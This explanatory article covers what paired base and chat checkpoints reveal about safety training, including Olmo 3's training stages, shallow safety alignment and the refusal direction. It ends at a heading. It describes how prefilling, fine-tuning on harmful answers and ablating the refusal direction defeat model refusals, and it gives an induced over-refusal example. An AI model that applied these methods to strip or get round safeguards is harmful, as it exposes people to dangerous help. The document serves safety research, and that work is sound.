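# What paired base and safety-tuned open checkpoints reveal about safety training

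## Base and chat checkpoints, and what comparing them can show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build these models in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, after which it can plausibly continue almost any document. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. A saved copy of the network's weights is called a checkpoint. For the same model, some developers publish both a base checkpoint, saved at the end of pretraining, and a chat checkpoint, saved at the end of post-training. Anyone with the hardware can download both, give them the same input and see what differs.

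Researchers compare base and chat checkpoints to learn what safety training does. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to stop a model from giving harmful help. Three findings from this work are widely known. Refusal in chat checkpoints seems to depend on a single direction in the network's internal activity. Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply. And further training on harmless data weakens a chat checkpoint's refusal. Together, these findings suggest that safety training adds a thin layer of safety to an otherwise intact base model. How well the evidence supports that conclusion depends on how researchers made each comparison and on what the two checkpoints are, which is less clear than their names imply.

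### How a base checkpoint becomes a chat checkpoint

Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because its developers released the data and checkpoints for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Most developers publish only the finished models.

The team pretrained the 7B model on 5.9 trillion tokens, training it only to predict the next token. Two shorter stages followed before the team called the result a base model. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve maths, code and question answering, and a final stage of 50 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle.

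Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, then went through three steps of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on prompts with example answers, so the model learns to imitate those answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the checkpoint where the step began. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer compares maths results with a reference answer and runs tests on code.

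The team adds safety data at SFT and again at DPO. The 7B model's SFT set of 2.27 million examples includes about 90,000 prompts from three safety collections, and the team had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answer them. The RL prompts fall into four categories (maths, coding, instruction following and general chat), none labelled as safety. The last two columns below give scores on the team's own safety benchmark, where higher is safer.

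| Step | Training data | Safety prompts | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | about 2.3 million examples | about 4% | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | about 6% | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| RL | about 100,000 prompts | no such category | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) | same prompts, more steps | no such category | – | 83.6 |

In the last row, the safety score rose by almost 15 points when Ettinger and colleagues extended RL on the 32B model from 750 steps to 2,300, even though this step had no dedicated safety data. Some of the general-chat prompts may have been harmful requests, and a model that reasons better may also be better at spotting them. Either way, a good part of the safety gain came from this step, and someone who had only the base and final checkpoints could not know that.

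The term "chat checkpoint" covers models trained in rather different ways, because developers use different alignment methods. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and classed the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models as aligned by preference optimisation, and the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning alone.

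### Which releases come in pairs

Developers choose whether to release both a base and a chat version of a model, and practice in late 2026 is mixed. Google publishes Gemma 4 in pre-trained and instruction-tuned variants, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. DeepSeek offers base and chat versions of both sizes of its V4 model, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meta released both forms of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and much of the research on pairs uses those two. Mistral Small 3.1 also has a base version, which Ettinger and colleagues used as a point of comparison for their own.

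Alibaba has released base checkpoints less consistently for its Qwen family. Qwen3 has a base at 8 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. For Qwen3.5, Qwen released a 9-billion-parameter base in February 2026, while the repository for the 397-billion-parameter model holds post-trained weights. The newest open release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out in December 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) mentions only one set of weights. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that Alibaba kept that generation's flagship closed.

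Moonshot AI released a base model for Kimi K2, which is still available in copies such as Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Base*. Moonshot's card for the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* describes a single model that always reasons before it answers, and lists no base. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models only in post-trained form. Researchers can still test refusal in gpt-oss or Qwen3 32B and intervene on it, but they have no base checkpoint to subtract from the post-trained one.

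Published base and chat weights may differ for reasons other than training. DeepSeek stores the V4 base weights mostly in an 8-bit number format and the chat weights in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit formats, so the two sets differ because of rounding as well as training.

Olmo 3 avoids most of this. A researcher can compare neighbouring stages instead of the first and last, and can look up what data went into the step between them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes such comparisons using 13 of the 7B checkpoints: the base, three stages of Think, three stages of Instruct (a version that answers directly), and six "RL-Zero" models that the Olmo team trained by RL straight from the base, with no SFT or DPO. Because SFT for Instruct started from the Think SFT checkpoint, the difference between the base and Instruct includes a round of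 reasoning training that is not apparent from Instruct's outputs. Olmo is also much smaller than the trillion-parameter models above, so findings about it may not apply to them.

### What researchers measure

Comparisons of internals mostly concern the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind all these models, keeps one long vector for each token and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, slightly simplified, a layer takes the vector xᵢ of the token at position i and computes

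hᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ)

Attn is the attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because every layer only adds to the same running vector, a researcher can read the vector after any layer, or change it there and see how the change affects later computation. Base and chat checkpoints have the same layers and vector length, and the chat weights started out as the base weights, so it makes sense to compare their vectors layer by layer.

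Researchers usually test behaviour with a fixed list of harmful requests. HEx-PHI sorts its requests into categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid. Arditi and colleagues used both JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, and HarmBench, which has a test set of 159 standard ones. Researchers commonly score the model's replies in one of two ways. Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock expression such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The other method uses a classifier, a second language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 2 for this on JailbreakBench. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is called the harmfulness rate, or the "attack success rate" when someone has first tried to weaken refusal.

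Phrase matching and classifiers can disagree. Suppose a model responds to a request for help with a crime with a rambling paragraph on the history of the relevant law. Phrase matching records a failure to refuse because the reply contains no stock phrase, even though the reply is useless to a criminal. Base checkpoints produce plenty of text like this, since they may repeat the question or invent three more instead of answering. If a reply opens with an apology and a warning but then supplies the help "for educational purposes", phrase matching records a refusal, while a good classifier records harm. Arditi and colleagues reported both scores for this reason, noting that phrase matching detects memorised refusals well but does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful.

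Classifiers are trained mostly on assistants' replies, so their labels are less reliable for a base checkpoint's looser output. They also score only the text the model is allowed to generate, which in this study was at most 512 tokens. The lists of requests are short, too. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

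Chat checkpoints also differ in how often they give harmful answers when no attack is used. On HarmBench, the three Llama 2 chat models gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of requests, and the three Qwen models to between 7% and 9.5%.

### Two problems with the subtraction

Besides safety, post-training teaches a model to take turns in conversation, call itself an AI assistant, write at a typical length and in a typical tone, and often reason at length. The difference between the base and chat checkpoints includes all of these changes. An internal feature that is strong in the chat checkpoint and weak in the base could be related to refusal, or it could just mark that an assistant is speaking.

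The side effects can be large. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, none of them a test of refusal, and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. On average, the finished Think model kept 38% of the base's diversity and Instruct kept 34%. The RL-Zero models, which had skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93%. So if a chat checkpoint's replies to harmful requests are much more uniform than its base's, some of that uniformity would probably be there without safety training.

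Safety examples can also improve a model's replies to ordinary requests. While choosing the SFT mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained an older Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained it again with up to 100,000 safety examples added. The score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to ordinary requests, rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 35.7 to 40.9. This is probably because safety examples are also examples of chat, which mathematics and code examples are not. In the DPO pairs for Think, the preferred answer to every prompt, including the harmful ones, came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer came from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. On harmful prompts, the training therefore rewards whatever the larger model does differently from the smaller one, which may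 be a better refusal or just better prose.

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers need two post-training runs from the same base model that differ only in their safety data. Running them takes far more work than downloading a released base and chat checkpoint.

Another problem is that the base checkpoint has often already been trained on some alignment data. Of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, about 6% were instruction data, and another 8% or so were reasoning traces written by other models. The instruction data included 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT set of Tülu 3, the institute's earlier post-training recipe. Tülu 3 had its own safety prompts, which the team later reused for Olmo 3, so the Olmo base was very probably trained on examples of refusal before post-training began. The team had a good reason to include the instruction data and the traces, since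 in a trial run they raised the average on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, with gains in every group of tasks. Developers who want strong models have little incentive to keep alignment data out of their base checkpoints.

Other developers have done similar things but disclosed less about them. The Qwen2 technical report describes mixing instruction data into pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to make unsafe output less likely. Any web crawl made since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 will also contain chatbot replies, including refusals. These practices and data sources make it less surprising that some base checkpoints already refuse some harmful requests.

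Some base checkpoints have already been trained on part of the chat prompt format. Chat checkpoints expect a template in which marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. On its card for the "pre-trained only" Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen notes that the model was already trained on these markers to make later fine-tuning more efficient. The Olmo team tried including such markers in midtraining but dropped them because the base model then produced them in its answers, and its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49 to 0. A comparison that uses the official chat template therefore prompts both base models with markers that only the Qwen base was trained on.

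The gap between the checkpoints overstates the effect of safety training, because post-training includes much more than safety training. It also understates the effect of alignment-style data over the whole of training, since the base is already partly aligned. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Olmo 3 allows a partial check on the second error because a researcher can use the checkpoint from before midtraining as the base, although its training data would still include chatbot text from the web.

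### Five ways of comparing

The simplest method is to compare outputs. A researcher gives both checkpoints the same prompt and partial reply, then compares the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. In principle, this can show where in a reply the checkpoints differ and by how much. It can't show how the networks produce those probabilities, since two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways.

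Comparing activations means examining the residual stream while the models run. This alone yields only correlations, such as a pattern that appears on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Researchers can also delete the pattern or add it. If refusal then disappears or appears, they have evidence that the behaviour depends on the pattern. Intervening on the chat checkpoint alone does not show when the mechanism arose, so researchers must also look for it in the base checkpoint before attributing it to post-training.

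Researchers can also subtract one checkpoint's weights from the other's to measure how large the change is and find which layers it is in. This requires no prompts, so the choice of test requests cannot bias the result. But the size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, because a small change in the right place can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Subtraction alone also does not show which part of the change concerns safety.

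Researchers train the chat checkpoint further on new data, which is harmless in the most telling experiments, and track the harmfulness rate. This can show whether refusal survives the ordinary customisation that users of open models do every day. If refusal drops, the model may have lost its safety training in particular, or it may have drifted away from its whole assistant persona.

Of these designs, only repeated training can attribute a difference to the safety data, because the experimenter keeps the base fixed and changes only that data. Repeating the experiment on bases from several pretraining runs, each with its own random starting point and data order, would also show whether the method produces the result consistently or only with one base. The main obstacle is the compute required, since varying the safety data means repeating post-training, and varying the base means repeating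 pretraining as well. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with roughly 47 days for everything before post-training and nine for post-training itself.

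## Comparing outputs: how many tokens does safety training change?

The easiest way to compare a base and a chat checkpoint is to let the chat checkpoint write a reply and check, at each token, what the base checkpoint would have written. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did this for 1,000 ordinary and safety-critical prompts and found that the two checkpoints mostly chose the same tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that the differences that matter for safety are in the first few tokens of a reply. The two papers measured different things on different text, though people often cite them together.

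### Ranking the chat checkpoint's tokens

Lin and colleagues had the chat checkpoint answer each prompt by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base checkpoint the same prompt and the reply so far, then looked up where the chat checkpoint's token ranked among the base checkpoint's candidates. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

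For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. The team repeated the test on Mistral 7B and its Instruct version, and on Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other developers made from the Llama 2 base by SFT alone. They reported a shifted share of 5% to 7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the Llama 2 averages. Llama 2's own chat version was trained with RL as well as SFT, so RL doesn't seem to have changed the share much.

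The same tokens often shifted in all three pairs, including "However", "cannot", "sorry", "Here", "To", "Thank" at the start of a reply, and "Rem", the first piece of the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. Tokens that stated facts rarely shifted. In a reply about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length did not shift. The differences also shrank as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat checkpoint's choice was on average among the base's top five, and near the end the base often gave it a probability close to 1.

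Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training teaches a model the style of an assistant while its knowledge comes from pretraining. They also tried to get the style without post-training, by giving base models a system prompt and three example exchanges. These models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat on their own benchmark.

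A small share of shifted tokens can still change a reply substantially. At 7.8%, a 300-token reply contains about 23 of them, and the base checkpoint's predictions agree with the rest only because they are conditioned on text that the chat checkpoint wrote. If the base had generated the reply itself, it might well have diverged at the first shifted token.

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested how much these few tokens can do. They had a large base model write the answer and brought in a small chat model whenever the base model's top candidate for the next token fell below a set probability. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama 2 70B base model alone solved 10.0% and the 7B chat model alone solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, close to Llama 2 70B Chat's 48.5%. On open-ended and safety-critical prompts, GPT-4o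 rated the combination about level with the chat models. A tenth of the tokens was therefore enough to close most of the gap between base and chat models, even in maths, where few people would call the difference stylistic. The small model's contributions included phrases such as "So, let's", after which the base model worked through the problem in steps.

Fei and colleagues repeated the rank test on larger pairs, Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and on OLMo 7B. The base and chat checkpoints ranked different tokens first mainly where the base gave its top token a low probability. On GSM8K, when the Llama 2 base gave its top token less than a 10% probability, the chat checkpoint ranked a different token first over 90% of the time.

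This finding shows a weakness in counting ranks. If the base spreads its probability over twenty reasonable words, the chat checkpoint's top token can easily rank sixth in the base while being not much less likely there than the base's own top token. The count can also miss large changes. A token that the base ranks second with a probability of 10%, and the chat checkpoint ranks first with 95%, counts only as "marginal", although the likely reply has completely changed.

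### KL divergence at each position

KL divergence avoids both problems because it uses the probabilities themselves. For a chat distribution P and a base distribution Q over the next token v, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose there are only two possible ways to continue, refusing and complying. At the first token of a reply to a harmful request, the chat checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is

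0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0 nats

Further into the reply, the chat checkpoint gives two candidate words 0.60 and 0.40, and the base gives them 0.55 and 0.45:

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.005 nats

The first difference is about 400 times as large as the second.

Comparing two checkpoints at every token requires running both on the same text. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, generated by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They measured the divergence between the chat and base models at each token of these answers, for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They used the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, enough to produce a basic refusal.

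The low values later in the curve are the worrying part. They mean that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat checkpoint continues it much as the base would. The probability of a complete harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can reduce the probability of a harmful reply to zero by teaching the model never to start one, even if the model would always continue one that had been started. Such a model passes any test in which it starts its own replies. But anyone who can write the opening words of the reply for it, which is known as prefilling, can still get a harmful reply, because training changed only how the model starts.

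### Giving a base checkpoint the start of a refusal

If safety training mostly changes how a model opens its replies, a base checkpoint should behave much more safely when someone supplies the opening for it. Chat checkpoints of the Llama 2 generation opened their refusals in very uniform ways. On requests from HEx-PHI, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues put openings like these at the start of the base checkpoints' replies, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was harmful.

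| Start of the reply | Llama 2 7B base: harmful | Gemma 7B base: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat checkpoints gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama 2) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the same requests. A few opening words therefore made the base checkpoints about as safe as the chat checkpoints by this measure. Qi and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because text that begins with a refusal usually goes on without doing what was asked, and a model can learn that pattern in pretraining. The wording also mattered, since an apology can lead into an answer. "I apologize" alone left about one reply in seven harmful.

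I would not read this as evidence that the base checkpoints can tell which requests to refuse.

The researchers chose the opening and supplied it only for harmful requests. The same words would presumably make a base checkpoint decline to give a cake recipe. The test therefore shows that the base checkpoint can continue a refusal, but not that it would start one when appropriate. The judge also counted any harmless reply as safe, even if it was off topic.

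### Moving the first tokens, and training the later ones

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small set of harmful answers and recorded what changed at each token position. The model's error on these answers was largest at the first few tokens, and so was the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the output distribution had changed most at the start of the reply.

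That alone is weak evidence, since the opening of a harmful answer is the part to which a refusing model assigns the lowest probability. A follow-up experiment is more convincing. The researchers added a penalty for departing from the original chat checkpoint's probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak after that. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples then gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty, so keeping the opening tokens' probabilities close to the original was nearly enough to preserve refusal. The penalty also reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning on some harmless datasets.

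The researchers then tried to make safety training deeper. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they gave the model only the request and trained it to refuse. Otherwise, they also gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to a refusal from there. To keep the model's everyday behaviour stable, they added ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers.

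| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model diverged more from the base over the later tokens of harmful answers, as the researchers had intended. Its replies in ordinary use were only slightly worse, with a judge preferring them to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Attacks that add optimised text to the request still succeeded about half as often as before, so either the fix was incomplete or the weakness has other causes too.

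In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same safety data in two ways, once with plain refusals and once with refusals that follow a harmful opening. The model trained on plain refusals still continued harmful openings in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on their length, compared with 4% to 21% for the other version. The improvement therefore came from the position of the refusals in the training data, not just from extra safety training. However, training on refusals that follow a harmful opening protected less well against harmful text that appeared partway through a refusal, so learning to recover from a harmful opening does not ensure that a model can recover elsewhere in a response.

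### Why the change might gather at the start

Qi and colleagues blame the training data, which contains few examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for SFT don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In RL, the model trains on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

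*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) also discusses the KL penalty, which preference training commonly uses to keep a model close to its starting point. The KL divergence over whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the replies the model writes. In the two-outcome example above, raising the chance of a refusal from 10% to 95% adds 2.0 nats at the first token. If the base model would then continue the refusal, the rest of the reply adds almost nothing. Changing the opening therefore gets the reward for refusing with little KL penalty.

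Lyu and colleagues offer a more formal account based on what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. In SFT, the loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training token. The pull on that token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, has size 1 − p. If the base model gives "I" a 5% chance as the first word of a reply, the pull is 0.95. If it gives "request" a 98% chance after "I cannot fulfill your", the pull is 0.02, and the model has almost nothing left to learn at that position.

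Their theorem extends this to the weights. It assumes that after some position the base model gives every next token in the training data a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those late positions is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. Each update therefore changes the late positions only slightly, so the model stays confident there and the next update changes them only slightly too. The result covers both SFT and DPO.

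Real models fit the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models assign to the next token in refusals and in harmful answers. These probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the square root in the bound equals 1, and the bound no longer guarantees that late gradients are small. The theorem also requires a tighter limit on the size of each update as the number of updates grows, so it describes training that does not move the model far. It does not cover RL, the step in which Olmo 3 32B made its largest safety gain. The measurements support the theorem less well than they support the general idea that late tokens are easier to predict and so contribute less to training.

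Another possible cause is the structure of language models, regardless of the data. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens get stronger training signals because they have shorter chains of dependence and influence every later prediction. This may contribute, but it can't be the full explanation, because the recovery examples used the ordinary SFT loss on the same kind of network and changed behaviour dozens of tokens into a reply. Training seems to act wherever the data contain tokens the model gave low probability, and in standard refusal data those are mostly in the opening.

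### Safety, style and position in one curve

The claim of shallow safety alignment rests on divergence curves for two pairs of models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Gemma from 2024, measured on answers that GPT-3.5 wrote. These answers are useful because a chat checkpoint that refuses would rarely produce a long harmful answer to measure, but they may be unlike anything either checkpoint would write. A low divergence at token 50 shows that both checkpoints predict GPT-3.5's text similarly, but not how the chat checkpoint would have phrased its own harmful answer or whether it would have left out the dangerous details.

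A bigger difficulty is that the curve would probably slope downwards even without safety training. Lin and colleagues found that divergence fell at later tokens on a set of prompts that included many ordinary ones. At the start of a reply, an assistant greets the user or restates the task, while a base checkpoint may not treat the prompt as something to answer at all. More context constrains the later tokens. To attribute the early peak to safety training, researchers would at least need to compare it with the peak on harmless requests.

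Some later work tries to separate safety-related changes from the rest. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 7B with its Instruct version on harmful questions only, and lists the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. This applies the method to a newer pair and focuses it on refusal, but the researchers chose the number 50, and the list can include an assistant's stock phrases as well as words that matter for safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) divides each token's average divergence into the amount typical of the positions where it occurs and a remainder specific to the token. A word like "sorry" would then stand out only if it diverged more than other words in the same positions.

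*EOPSA* (2026) sorts the tokens on which a student model differed from the teacher that was training it to be safe. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of these and carried 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest of the divergence came from function words, style and other differences. The share unrelated to safety is probably even larger between a base and a chat checkpoint, because they differ in far more ways than two models compared specifically to teach safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence fits the broader hypothesis in selected models but does not establish that post-training changes only style.

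### Reasoning models and newer training methods

Some safety training now makes use of models' ability to reason about a request before answering. The recent measurements below start from models that had already been post-trained, so they isolate the effect of safety training better than a base-to-chat comparison does. But they can't confirm or overturn the original curves, because they don't start from base models.

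*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models with RL to assess a request's intent, keep both the reasoning and the answer harmless, and make the two agree. On safety data, divergence from the model before safety training stayed high throughout the response. On general data it stayed low, which makes a general change of style an unlikely explanation. But the method also taught the model to write out a safety analysis in a set order, and this new format alone will produce differences at many positions. The sustained divergence therefore shows that the training changed responses well beyond the opening, but not how much of that change was needed for safety.

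*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how format affects these curves. Its models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a line that says whether to comply or refuse, then the reply. Between a model before and after RL, given the same instructions, the divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The paper also compares the model before RL with and without those instructions. Although the weights were identical, the two output distributions differed sharply from the first token and stayed apart throughout. A large divergence can come with a small gain in safety. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instructions alone raised the average share of safe replies to multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 66.3%, while RL raised it to 90.4%.

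Training on reasoning can also leave some behaviour nearly unchanged. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a small Qwen chat model that learned from a larger model's reasoning traces. Averaged over the whole response, divergence from the starting model was lower for unsafe responses than for safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe ones came from behaviour the training had failed to change. This average can't show where in the text the two kinds of response differ.

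The change can also be spread across a reply without changing the model's weights. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, repeatedly adjust the token probabilities of an entire draft reply to raise its score from a reward model. For one harmful request, the divergence from the first draft reached around 5 nats at most positions and close to 8 at some later ones. One request is weak evidence, but because the method adjusts all positions together, it is less likely to concentrate the change in the opening than training on refusals is.

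Ma and colleagues also used their models' decision line for a new version of the refusal-prefix test. When they forced the line to read "refuse", every reply was safe, even before RL. Removing the line from the format reduced safety more than any other change they tried. An ordinary chat checkpoint has no such line to read or overwrite. If it refuses from the first word, the refusal must be determined before it writes anything, so the evidence has to be in its activations.

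## Intervening on activations: is refusal a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues looked for what determines a refusal before the reply begins by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests in their 13 chat models, which range from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that seemed to control refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

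A direction is a line through the space of possible residual-stream vectors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a single direction is a very small part of what the model can represent. Later studies have confirmed that one direction can control refusal, but they have also found others that do, and they differ on what the original one represents.

### How the researchers found it

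Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran each chat model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the template tokens that come after the request. By that point the model has read the whole request but has not started its reply. For each layer and token position, they averaged the vectors for the two groups and subtracted:

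r = (mean over harmful requests) − (mean over harmless requests)

A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. To pick one, the researchers tried each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Removing the chosen vector had to make refusal unlikely on harmful requests and leave the next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged. Adding it had to make refusal likely on harmless requests. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the probability of the tokens that usually open that model's refusals, such as "I". They excluded the last layers because a direction there might only block that word.

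Their two tests ask different questions. Adding the direction asks whether it is enough to cause refusal. The researchers add r to the residual stream at the layer it came from, at every token:

x′ = x + r

Removing it, which they call directional ablation, asks whether refusal needs it. With r̂ for r rescaled to length 1, they compute

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The product r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along the direction, and the formula removes that component from x. The formula is applied at every layer and every token, so no later layer can add the direction back.

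A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the harmful requests have a mean activation of (4,1) and the harmless ones a mean of (1,1). Then r = (3,0) and r̂ = (1,0). Adding r moves the harmless mean to (4,1), the harmful mean. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero and keeps the second, so an activation of (3,4) becomes (0,4). Both means become (0,1), so removal deletes the distinction for every input rather than simply making a harmful request look like a harmless one.

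The unmodified models refused nearly every JailbreakBench request. Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased harmful answers. Adding it on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions made the models refuse requests they would normally have answered. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. None of these test requests were used to choose the direction, so the selection alone does not explain its success.

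### Side effects and an exception

The loss of refusal would mean little if removing the direction had also badly damaged the model, so the researchers compared benchmark scores with and without the direction. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to draw popular but false answers. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

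| Chat model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on general knowledge and school maths hardly changed, but TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where a good answer often resembles a refusal.

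Llama 2 is a partial exception to the main result. Its default system prompt, the text placed before the user's request, contains explicit safety guidelines. Removing the direction led Llama 2 7B to give harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without this prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen's much shorter system prompt had little effect, and further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts does not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

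So at least for Llama 2, whether refusal needs this direction depends on the prompt. The direction came from prompts without the system prompt, so it may not capture the activations through which the system prompt makes the model refuse.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not optimal and that the direction's meaning is unclear. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the vector. The vector itself might represent harm or danger, or something that has no simple name.

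### Many directions that pass the tests

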